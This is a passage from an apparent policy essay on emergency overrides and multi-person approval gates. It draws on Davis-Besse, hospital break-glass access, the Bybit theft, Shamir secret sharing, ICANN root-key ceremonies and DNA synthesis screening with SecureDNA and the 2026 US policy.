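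The pumps were three levels down, under a padlocked hatch, and the valves were chained and locked. Two operators ran to the hatch, against company rules. The one behind threw the keys to the one in front, who had the padlock off by the time his colleague arrived. Two others went to the valves and had both open in about three and a half minutes. On the way, one operator worried that he had no keys for the valves or the doors. He had a plastic card for the electronic readers, but those cards sometimes broke.

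Restarting the pumps took much longer than getting through the locks. Neither of the men at the pumps had ever restarted one, and they made no progress until a more experienced colleague came with a valve wrench. The NRC estimated that trained operators would have restored the water about five minutes earlier.

There was also an electric backup pump, which the control room could once have started with a single switch. The plant had disabled it that January because its pipework might burst and damage the emergency pumps next to it. To restore it, the assistant shift supervisor had to fetch a key, open four valves and replace the fuses, at four places in the plant. He did this in about four minutes, although colleagues who had walked through the same steps had needed 15 to 20.

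Water began to flow again at 1:51, after nearly 12 minutes without any. Analyses for the plant suggested that the staff had about 30 minutes to act before water stopped fully covering the core. Nobody timed the padlocks separately, but the account suggests that they delayed the staff by only seconds. The investigators still warned that locked doors and valves "had the potential for significantly hampering" the operators. That seems fair, since a dropped key ring or a broken card could have changed the outcome.

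The NRC later worked out whether that potential justified checking every locked door at every plant. The NRC's *Issue 122*, its review of the lessons from Davis-Besse, found that there had in fact been no problems with locks that night. For a plant with two emergency pumps, the staff multiplied these estimates:

- 0.67 losses of main feedwater a year
- a 1 in 1,000 chance that the emergency supply fails too
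- a 1.5% chance that last-resort cooling fails
- a 10% chance of a human error at the lock, such as bringing the wrong key
- a 10% chance that nobody puts the error right in time

Multiplying these estimates gives about one core meltdown in ten million years of operation. A review of the locks would cost at least $200,000 per plant, or about $444,000 for each person-rem (a unit of collective radiation dose) avoided. The NRC, whose benchmark was $2,000 per person-rem, dropped the issue.

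The two 10% figures are guesses, and the 1.5% is probably too low. Elsewhere in the same review, the NRC judged 10% more realistic for last-resort cooling. Replacing the 1.5% with 10% lowers the cost to about $67,000 per person-rem, still more than thirty times the benchmark. The NRC's decision therefore looks sound, at least for plants where staff can locate the keys in an emergency.

The NRC doubted the 1.5% because the shift supervisor had the authority to order last-resort cooling and didn't use it. This cooling means pumping water through the reactor itself and letting radioactive coolant escape into the containment building. A colleague suggested it twice, and the operations superintendent told him by telephone to prepare for it if water didn't return within a minute. The steam generators had already reached the point at which the written procedure called for it, although the instruments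 didn't show this clearly. He waited because he expected the water back at any moment and because the step would have meant a long shutdown and clean-up. "It's a pretty drastic step," he told the investigators. He was right about the water, but an override that is very expensive to use is likely to be used late, even when nobody can veto it.

### What the rules say about getting in fast

Locks did stop people at other plants. *Fission Stories #56* (Lochbaum, 2011) describes a case at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. In September 1985, staff were practising shutting down the reactor from outside the control room when a valve failed to open. The operator who went to open it by hand found the room locked because of the radiation inside.

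When a pipe ruptured at the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986, water got into one card reader and knocked out the card system for the whole plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Pipe Rupture at Surry Nuclear Plant Kills Four Workers*. The doors failed closed, and an operator trapped in a stairwell had trouble breathing as carbon dioxide from the fire suppression system reached him. Guards stood at the important doors to help people through until the system came back about 20 minutes later.

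The US security rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.55, requires each plant to design its access controls to allow authorised people to enter and leave rapidly in an emergency, or in a situation that could lead to one. Each plant must also have procedures that give emergency staff prompt access to the affected areas and equipment. The rule doesn't define "prompt" in minutes, so each plant has to work out how quickly staff need to reach its own equipment.

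The same regulation also adds gates. During a credible threat, nobody may be alone in a vital area. Each plant has two alarm stations, and an operator in one can't switch off a lock on a protected door without the agreement of the operator in the other. This is a sensible precaution against an insider, but it lets either operator block remote unlocking. If one station stopped answering, staff would presumably need keys or a guard at the door. US rules also let a plant suspend security measures altogether when public safety immediately requires it. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the suspension, so one qualified person can set the gate aside.

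These details may change, because in June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). According to the NRC's summary, several requirements that now prescribe a method would instead specify the result a plant must achieve. That would be a modest change for emergency entry, since the present clause already largely specifies a result.

### Hospital records and the override that everyone used

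A hospital faces the opposite balance of harms from an airline. A doctor who can't see that an unconscious patient is allergic to a drug may kill the patient, while a doctor who reads a record without good reason usually does a smaller harm, to privacy. The US regulation 45 CFR 164.312 requires a procedure for emergency access, including during power cuts and computer failures, but doesn't prescribe break-glass access. It also requires a way to record and examine activity in the system.

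The software's normal rules might let nurses open only the records of patients on their own ward. A nurse who needs another patient's record has to "break the glass". The system shows a warning, opens the record as soon as the nurse gives a reason, and logs the reason for someone to review.

This arrangement is weak because the reviewer is the only real check and can read only so many entries. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. In a single month, more than 40% of users overrode the normal rules, and they did so for more than half of the patients. The paper concluded that the overrides were too common to count as exceptions. Many of the recorded reasons were stock phrases or otherwise uninformative, and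 the log was too large for anyone to check for misuse.

If the staff of a hospital group override access rules 100,000 times a month and a reviewer needs two minutes for each entry, the group needs about twenty full-time reviewers. They would spend nearly all their time checking legitimate access, since most people who open a record are treating the patient. A nurse who looked up a neighbour and picked "treatment" from a menu would leave the same entry as a colleague treating a patient.

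Those figures are more likely to reflect normal rules that didn't fit the work than mass snooping. Patients move between wards, specialists advise on cases elsewhere, and staff cover for one another. A rule that ignores this makes staff override it for routine care, and they soon learn to click through the warning. If so, the remedy is to widen the normal rules until overrides are rare enough for somebody to read the records. This gives up some formal protection, but the hospital had already lost that protection once staff were routinely overriding the rules.

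### Designing an override

The three cases answer the same design questions differently:

| | Cockpit door | Locks at Davis-Besse | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the override | Anyone with the emergency code | Operators with a key | Any clinician with a login |
| Who can refuse | A pilot in the cockpit | Nobody, once the operator has the key | Nobody |
| How long it waits | 15 seconds | No wait | No wait |
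| What it unlocks | The door, for 5 seconds | One hatch or valve | One patient's record |
| Who reviews it | Investigators, after an accident | The regulator, after an accident | Hospital staff, from a log |

The right to refuse matters most, because anyone who can cancel the override has a veto even in an emergency. Limiting that right is hard. A door that accepted only one refusal per flight would have given the Germanwings captain a chance to get in, but it would also have let in a hijacker who had the code and could wait five minutes. A controller on the ground could decide between the two sides, but then the door would depend on a radio link and on someone who can't see what is happening. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether they expect the dangerous person to be inside or outside. The same would apply to shared control of AI training runs if one government or company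 could cancel the others' emergency access.

A waiting period must be long enough for an honest person to refuse, but it must end well before the harm occurs. Fifteen seconds met both conditions on flight 9525, where the descent lasted ten minutes, so a shorter wait would have made no difference. At Davis-Besse, a wait of even ten minutes at each lock would have used up a third of the time available.

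It also helps if an override opens as little as possible. The cockpit door locks again after five seconds, and breaking the glass on one patient's record leaves the others closed. The drawback of narrow overrides is that an operator who has to open five locks needs five keys, a problem the assistant shift supervisor at Davis-Besse nearly faced.

How often people use an override depends partly on the consequences of using it. Typing a reason takes a Norwegian nurse a few seconds, while flooding a containment building with radioactive coolant can close a plant for months. There ought to be a consequence between these two that deters casual use without making people hesitate in a real emergency, and an automatic report to a named superior might come close. Counting overrides is an easy way to check for casual use, since a count that rises month after month usually means that staff now treat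 the emergency route as the normal one.

Review afterwards may deter a nurse who could lose her job, but no log or inquiry could have deterred the Germanwings co-pilot.

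## How many approvers should a gate require?

Adding an approver can make a wrongful opening less likely, but that person may be asleep, ill or on a plane when a legitimate request arrives. If the approvers act independently, a short formula gives the size of both effects.

### The k-of-n calculation

Suppose each of n approvers says yes with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that at least k of them say yes is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

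C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Each term is the chance that exactly i people say yes.

If each approver in a two-of-three gate agrees to 1% of bad requests, the chance that exactly two agree to a given bad request is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297%. The chance that all three do is 0.01³, or 0.0001%, so the gate approves about 0.03% of bad requests. By the same formula, if each approver is reachable 95% of the time, at least two of the three are reachable 99.3% of the time.

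| Gate | Wrongful approval | Enough approvers reachable | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 95% | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 90.3% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 99.3% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 3 |

Adding a third person to a two-of-two gate, so that any two of the three can approve, triples the risk of wrongful approval because three different pairs could make the mistake. But the gate is stuck less than 1% of the time instead of almost 10%, and no single person has a veto. Three of five does better on every count, but it requires finding, training and paying five people.

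If there is also a 0.2% chance that one deception, such as a forged order, fools every approver at once, the risk of wrongful approval becomes 1.2% for one approver, 0.21% for two of two, 0.23% for two of three and 0.20% for three of five. A second approver is still well worth having, but adding more hardly helps, because no number of approvers can bring the total risk below 0.2%.

Separating the approvers better would reduce the risk far more than adding approvers. If better separation cut the chance that one lie fools everyone to 0.02%, a two-of-two gate would have a total risk of 0.03%, about a seventh of the risk with five approvers without that separation. All these percentages are illustrative, and a real attacker would raise the risk by looking for a trick that works on everyone.

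### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves used such a trick to steal about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The wallet required several signatures, and Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that three of the six signers, presumably all Bybit staff, validly signed the transaction that enabled the theft.

The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer from an offline wallet to one connected to the internet. They used a web page run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, attackers had tricked one of the supplier's developers, taken over his workstation and stolen temporary login credentials. They worked during his normal hours to avoid notice, and altered the page to affect only Bybit's wallets. The page showed the expected transfer, but the transaction the staff signed gave the attackers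 control of the wallet. The attackers emptied it within 13 Ethereum blocks, or about two and a half minutes.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. DL News reported that two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, traced it to the supplier, and Bybit said neither firm had found any compromise of Bybit's own systems. Bybit had hired both firms and had an interest in that conclusion, but the supplier also confirmed the break-in on its side.

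Bybit was still partly at fault. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that helped trace the money, says the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware device, which gave them a second display. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but such a system can classify a transaction as normal when authorised staff have signed it.

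Requiring all six signatures would probably have changed nothing, since the other three signers would have looked at the same page. The Wilson Center suggests simulating a transaction before signing it, checking the raw data outside the web page, and delaying large withdrawals. The delay would help only if somebody used the time to check the withdrawal in some other way.

### Splitting a key

Enforcing a threshold with metal locks quickly becomes impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) quotes a textbook puzzle about 11 scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Every group of five must lack the key to some lock, and that lock must be different for each group. If two groups lacked the same key, they couldn't open the cabinet together, even though they would have at least six people between them. There are 462 ways to choose five people from 11,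 so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's alternative is to split one secret number mathematically. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Each person gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points fix the line, so two people can work out where it crosses the axis. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

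With ordinary whole numbers, a single point still reveals a little about the secret. The holder of (2, 13) knows that 13 is the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be odd. Shamir prevents this by keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of people. With the prime 11, the points become (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope now fits any given point, so all 11 secrets are equally likely and a lone holder learns nothing about the secret.

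For a threshold of k, the line becomes a curve

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁x^(k−1)

where D is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Person i receives the value q(i). Any k points fix the curve and reveal D, while k − 1 points leave every value of D equally likely. A threshold of three, for example, uses a parabola.

The scheme is also easy to adapt. A company can issue a new point to a new executive without changing anyone else's. It can draw a new curve through the same secret, so that a thief can't combine points stolen before the change with points stolen after it. It can give its president three points and each vice-president two. SecureDNA, a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, also splits a key among several holders.

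Secret sharing protects the key only until people use it. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine briefly rebuilds the key from three executives' cards and then destroys it. Anyone who had tampered with the machine could keep a copy. Bybit's signers avoided this problem because each added a separate signature, but requiring several signatures didn't ensure that they knew what they were signing.

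Shamir also saw that requiring everyone's agreement could paralyse a group. He recommended splitting the key into 2k − 1 pieces when k are needed to recover it, as in two of three or three of five. The owners can then lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, while a thief who gets k − 1 pieces learns nothing about it.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, explains in *Inside the Room* that a root key protects the system from forgery. The root key signs a second key, which signs the data at the top of the system. Without a trustworthy chain of signatures, people could unknowingly end up on malicious sites.

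ICANN keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA, ICANN's operational arm, requires three of seven outside officers to activate a device and at least three to be present while it is active (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which manages the second key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers, seven for each site, and also seven people who hold shares of a recovery key and 12 backups.

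Each officer brings a physical key that opens a safe deposit box at the site, and the box holds a smartcard credential for the device. The published policy sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344, so the protection comes from the boxes, the secure room and the witnesses.

ICANN holds about four signing ceremonies a year. The one on 12 August 2026 was scheduled for four hours, with the next day in reserve. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the script, the computer logs and footage from three cameras. ICANN was replacing the root key at the time, so the staff prepared separate signatures for proceeding with the change and for postponing or reversing it.

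IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that ICANN calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case of delayed flights. If each has a 95% chance of arriving, calling only three would leave the ceremony short about one time in seven. Calling four reduces that to about one in 70, and calling five to roughly one in 900.

If the devices fail, recovering the root key from a backup takes five of the seven recovery shares. The higher threshold makes sense because these shares are held around the world, outside the guarded sites. Five dishonest holders would still need the encrypted backup, which is kept in a safe at each site. Every holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

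Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff first look for another date if too few officers can come. If there isn't time, the officers can send their keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging, or staff can drill open the deposit boxes while being filmed. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA added the option of making extra signatures in advance when it expects a long disruption and locking them away until they are needed.

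The officers don't have a firm veto, because a drill can open the box without them. The procedure covers officers who are unavailable and doesn't mention officers who refuse, but the drill would work in either case. The officers probably help most by making secret misuse very difficult, since ICANN would have to explain why it had signed without them.

As a last resort, staff can create a temporary root key elsewhere. That would be disruptive, because computers around the world would have to be updated to trust it. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) describes the planned replacement of the root key as a multi-year process, due to finish in October 2026.

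ICANN's gate suits work that staff can schedule months ahead. The policy requires ICANN to be able to arrange a ceremony with at least 30 days' notice, which would be too long a wait for a gate that receives urgent requests every day.

### Why more guards can mean less security

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against a popular response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was to put more guards at nuclear sites. He argued that extra guards could reduce security in three ways:

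- Common-mode error: one failure defeats several safeguards at once. A new guard may be an insider who helps the attackers get past all the others.
- Social shirking: each guard makes less effort because others are also watching.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks. The generals who moved nuclear weapons closer to the front once they had locks did something similar.

Corrupt insiders are a greater risk among guards than among approvers. If one guard in a thousand would help an attacker, a force of 20 has about a 2% chance of including one, and that guard may be able to do great harm alone. A single corrupt approver can't open a gate that requires two approvals. But adding approvers without raising the number of approvals required gives an attacker more people to recruit.

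How much shirking matters depends heavily on how quickly effort falls. In a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with models in which each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The formulas give these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

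| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the first model implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He had no data to show which curve is right, but he cited interviews suggesting that some American plants had overworked their guards after 2001 and rushed the checks on new ones. But larger forces can withstand one traitor more easily and have enough people for a two-person rule.

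Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Common-mode error made security worse as guards were added, and shirking aggravated the effect, but overcompensation didn't cause a backfire. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, so this is weak evidence about real guards. Taken together, this work gives good reason to doubt that a fifth or sixth approver adds much, but it does little to undermine the case for requiring a second.

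### Keeping approvers independent

The most direct defense against a theft like Bybit's is for each approver to check the request on a separate display, running different software from a different supplier. The display also has to be readable, because a person who sees only a long string of digits will probably approve it anyway. ICANN's procedure has staff compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, before they sign. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but somebody still has to check that the original was correct.

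Choosing approvers from separate employers protects against a manager who pressures all of them at once. ICANN already requires its officers to have separate employers. This separation helps less if the organisations all get their information from the same source, as allied states might if they had to approve rules for AI chips.

Randomly assigning approvers makes it harder to recruit the right people in advance and keeps the same two colleagues from falling into the habit of trusting each other. Suppose two of 20 approvers are corrupt. A requester who can choose the approvers can pick those two every time, whereas a computer choosing two at random would pick both only once in 190 draws on average. Somebody has to watch for repeated draws, or a dishonest requester could keep claiming that the chosen approvers were unreachable until the corrupt pair came up.

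Drills address shirking and overconfidence, because approvers who know that some requests are fake have a reason to read them all. Staff who handle nuclear weapons face frequent surprise inspections, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. Bunn recommends that independent teams design such exercises, since guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking.

Measuring small error rates takes a lot of drills. An approver would have to reject about 300 fake requests in a row before an examiner could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Showing that a deception aimed at the whole group works less than 0.2% of the time would take about 1,500 group tests without a failure. Finding a bad habit takes far fewer drills. If Bybit had once shown its signers a harmless transaction that didn't match the web page, it might have learned that they weren't reading their devices.

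## How do gates on the making of DNA and on dangerous pathogens work?

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA from a sequence stored on a computer. Biologists use custom DNA to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but the same machine can make the genes of a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check each order before they fill it. Examining what the machine is about to make is closer to what a gate on AI training would have to do than checking only whether somebody has the code, as a nuclear lock does.

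### Why check DNA orders?

Anyone can download the published genome of a virus. Turning that file into a virus takes physical DNA, and most laboratories have bought theirs from specialist companies. These companies receive each order as text, which a computer can compare with a list of hazards. This makes physical DNA easier to monitor than genome data, just as AI chips are easier to monitor than model weights.

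Concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA began in 2002, when scientists used it to make poliovirus. Private companies took the first steps against misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The poliovirus DNA cost more than $10 per base pair, or "letter". Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) report in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and that the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

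Members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, but an attacker needs only one supplier from the other 20%. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that companies that don't screen also have a market advantage, because they avoid a modest cost that their competitors bear.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, weaken this control further. A DNA supplier sees every order and can call the customer's employer about a strange one. The seller of a benchtop synthesizer may see only the purchase of the machine, and the owner can then use it for years or resell it. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a machine can cost less than $50,000.

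The check therefore has to move into the machine, where the person it is meant to stop may have hours alone to tamper with it. Baum and colleagues concede that software can't prevent this. If the hardware can run without a check, the owner can skip the screening.

### One order through SecureDNA

Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. Their main difficulty was secrecy. A complete list of hazards on every machine would be useful to an attacker, especially if it included threats that few people knew about. Customers, meanwhile, don't want outsiders to read their orders, which may contain trade secrets. SecureDNA compares the order with the list without showing either to the other side:

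1. The customer sends a sequence to a supplier or a benchtop machine. Software there cuts it into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 letters, so an order of 1,000 letters has 971 windows of 30. It also works out which proteins the DNA could produce and cuts those into windows of 20 amino acids.
2. The software disguises each window with a random number and sends it to several keyservers, each of which holds one share of a secret key.
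3. The keyservers apply their shares and return the results. The software combines them and removes the disguise, which leaves a hash, a scrambled value that stands for the window.
4. The software sends the hashes to a database server, which holds hashes of hazardous windows made with the same key. Identical windows have identical hashes, so the server can find a match without being able to read the order or the list.
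5. The server answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and adds a signed, dated receipt that shows which version of the list it used.

The answer is final for a benchtop machine but only advice for a supplier, whose staff can look into the order themselves.

The disguise relies on arithmetic that also works with small numbers. Suppose every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, the window corresponds to the number 4, and the secret key is 5. The hash is then 4⁵, which leaves 12. The customer's software doesn't have the key and must not reveal the 4, so it picks a random number, 3, and sends 4³, which leaves 18. The keyserver raises 18 to the power of 5 and returns the remainder, 3. The software raises this result to the power of 4 and gets 12, the correct hash. The last step undoes the disguise because 3 × 4 = 12, and raising the hash to the power of 12 leaves it unchanged.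 The keyserver receives only the 18, which could have come from any window. The real system does the same with enormous numbers.

Without a secret key, anyone could hash huge numbers of possible windows and look for them in the database. The keyservers prevent this by limiting how many hashes each user can request. In Baum and colleagues' illustration, Shamir's secret sharing splits the key among five keyservers, and any three can calculate a hash together. Unlike Shamir's cheque-signing machine, the servers never rebuild the key. They also replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks.

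Three of five servers must take part, but they don't approve orders as Bybit's signers or ICANN's officers approve actions. The servers can't read the data they process, so none of them can reject a particular order. The threshold protects the list and keeps the system working when two servers are down. If three were down, every machine that fails closed would stop.

The list of hazards includes some predicted variants, because an attacker might change a few letters, and leaves out short stretches of DNA that also occur in harmless genes. On benchtop machines, SecureDNA also accounts for the risk that users tamper with the chemical supplies so that the machine makes something other than the sequence in the file.

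### Permission in advance

Some laboratories need hazardous DNA for legitimate work, such as developing a vaccine. SecureDNA gives them exemption tokens, which are signed permissions to make sequences that screening would otherwise block.

A researcher chooses a hazard from a menu or submits a sequence, then asks the local biosafety officer for approval. The officer signs the request with a security key, which produces a token that allows those sequences through the database for that researcher. A laboratory can also get one token for everything its officer has already approved it to work on, and the head of the laboratory can share that token with its members. Whoever places an order must prove their identity with a one-time code or a hardware key that costs $20 to $30.

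Baum and colleagues give the example of a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine. It would request one exemption for influenza A in general and another for the most dangerous strains of bird flu. Its members could then order that DNA for delivery to the laboratory's registered address, or make it on a benchtop machine, without asking again. Each order would notify the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers.

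This combines prior consent with the after-the-fact review that hospitals use. The officer approves a type of work once, so they can focus on unusual requests and an urgent order needn't wait for a signature. But if a token covers too much, the notices are the only check on each order, and a busy officer may stop reading them. The officer and the researcher usually have the same employer, so this approval is less independent than one from an outside body.

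The right to issue tokens passes from the SecureDNA Foundation to national authorities, and from them to local officers and laboratories. Sherman and colleagues call the foundation the system's single root of trust. Splitting the hashing key among five servers therefore doesn't split the power to grant exemptions. If one person at the foundation can use its signing key alone, a k-of-n rule like ICANN's would be a sensible addition.

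### The test and the bill

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences, totaling 67 million base pairs, that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 6 million of the base pairs stored computer data, and the rest were for biological research. The system flagged 0.91% of the sequences but would have let them through, and it refused another 0.41%, or roughly 600. Many of the refusals appeared to come from one customer ordering many variants of the same gene. The designers estimate that the system would at first refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

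They found no random false alarms. None of the data-storage sequences triggered a flag, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. Counting all these refusals as correct is generous, because nearly two-fifths involved relatives of the listed viruses rather than the viruses themselves. Almost all of these relatives can make people or animals ill, so refusing them may well be right, but a researcher who studies one would still need an exemption.

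The sample is also small compared with the market. Even with no false alarms in 67 million base pairs, the true rate could be as high as one in about 22 million. At that rate, a very large supplier that makes around 300 billion base pairs a year would get about 37 false alarms a day. Chance matches should be much rarer than that, though, unless the list is enormous, because a window of 30 letters has more than a billion billion possible spellings.

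A low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many hazards get through. The designers also tested the system on known hazards and lightly disguised ones, but an attacker who studied the system would be a harder test. They expect AI tools that design new proteins to gradually make screening less effective, because a new protein can do the same harm as a known one without resembling anything on the list.

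The computing is very cheap:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prototype servers, for 10 billion base pairs a year | about $8,000 a year |
| Server hardware for the whole world's synthesis for five years | $50,000 once |
| Computers for a very large supplier | $6,000 once, or $4,000 a year in the cloud |
| Small computer for a benchtop machine | $50 |

Screening with the prototype costs 80 cents per million base pairs. This figure excludes salaries for the people who maintain the list, watch for attacks and sign exemptions, but it shows that the price of computing is no reason to leave DNA unscreened.

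### What outside reviewers found

Sherman and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined about 64,000 lines of SecureDNA's code and used software that works out every essentially different way an exchange of messages can unfold. They found two weaknesses in how the parts of the system communicated, but didn't break the cryptography.

The connection between a supplier and the servers authenticated only the servers, which couldn't verify who was sending queries. A corrupt keyserver could therefore send queries in an honest supplier's name and get around the limits that protect the hazard list. The reviewers built a working demonstration of this attack but rated the risk as low, because an attacker would first have to take over a server or trick a supplier into trusting a false one, and monitoring would eventually reveal the extra queries.

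The second weakness was that the database's answers weren't tied to particular questions. If a supplier had reconnected in a certain way, an attacker might have swapped the answers to two orders, so that a hazardous one went ahead and a harmless one didn't. SecureDNA's software didn't allow such reconnections, but a later version might have. An approval should identify exactly what it approves, or somebody may be able to use it for something else.

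Version 1.1.0 of SecureDNA replaced the faulty authentication with the reviewers' alternative. That version also has an optional mode in which the database signs its answer together with a fingerprint of the question. The reviewers thought this could fix the second weakness if SecureDNA had implemented it properly, but they hadn't studied it.

The two teams disagreed about how important it was to keep the list secret. SecureDNA's developers said secrecy wasn't very important, since most known hazards are already public, and that they relied mainly on monitoring to catch misuse. The reviewers replied that a much simpler system would do if the list didn't need to be secret. The reviewers' case seems stronger. Even if most of the hazards are public, the list also contains a few new ones, and an attacker who saw it would learn which variants the system can recognise.

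Cryptographers had already proved that the underlying mathematics was secure, but their proofs didn't cover the messages around it. Sherman and colleagues mention a similar flaw in a well-known 1978 protocol that nobody noticed for 17 years.

### The American policy of November 2026

Screening protects people only if suppliers use it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which puts pressure on suppliers by requiring anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

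Approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep the records for at least eight years. NIST, the US standards agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems by trying to defeat them. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers in compliance.

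A new benchtop machine must not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, but the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

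The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The framework set the threshold at 200 bases and would have lowered it to 50 in October 2026, according to guidance from Rutgers University. It would also have required manufacturers of benchtop machines to build in screening from that month, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). So the main improvement is verification by somebody other than the supplier, although NTI also treats the lock on benchtop machines as an advance on the framework, which it says covered their sale. The change brings a delay, because the new policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect only in October 2027.

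*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, relayed reactions gathered by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed the policy but said some key terms were vague. He also expected the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

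The largest gap is that privately funded buyers don't have to comply. The policy binds the buyers who already have the most oversight, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. It could still protect against other buyers if suppliers decide that screening everyone is easier than running two systems, as Esvelt hopes. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to join. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier that sells in the American market, and bills in both chambers would do part of this. Technology executives and scientists had called for mandatory screening in June 2026, in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

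Benchtop machines already in use are exempt too. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that people could misuse these older machines. AI chips already in data centres would present the same problem. Gronvall also pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that never sells to the United States would have no such incentive.

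The 50-base threshold is another weakness, because someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. SecureDNA can check orders as short as 30 bases, so a lower limit is technically possible. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call the policy a big step. But they say that advances in joining short pieces make it unsafe to screen only gene-length orders. They also say that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate. As far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

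### A second person in the laboratory

Screening cannot stop a scientist who already has a dangerous microbe. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who had legitimate access to the spores. Investigators pointed to the long evenings he had spent alone in a containment laboratory shortly before the mailings. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and some of his colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion.

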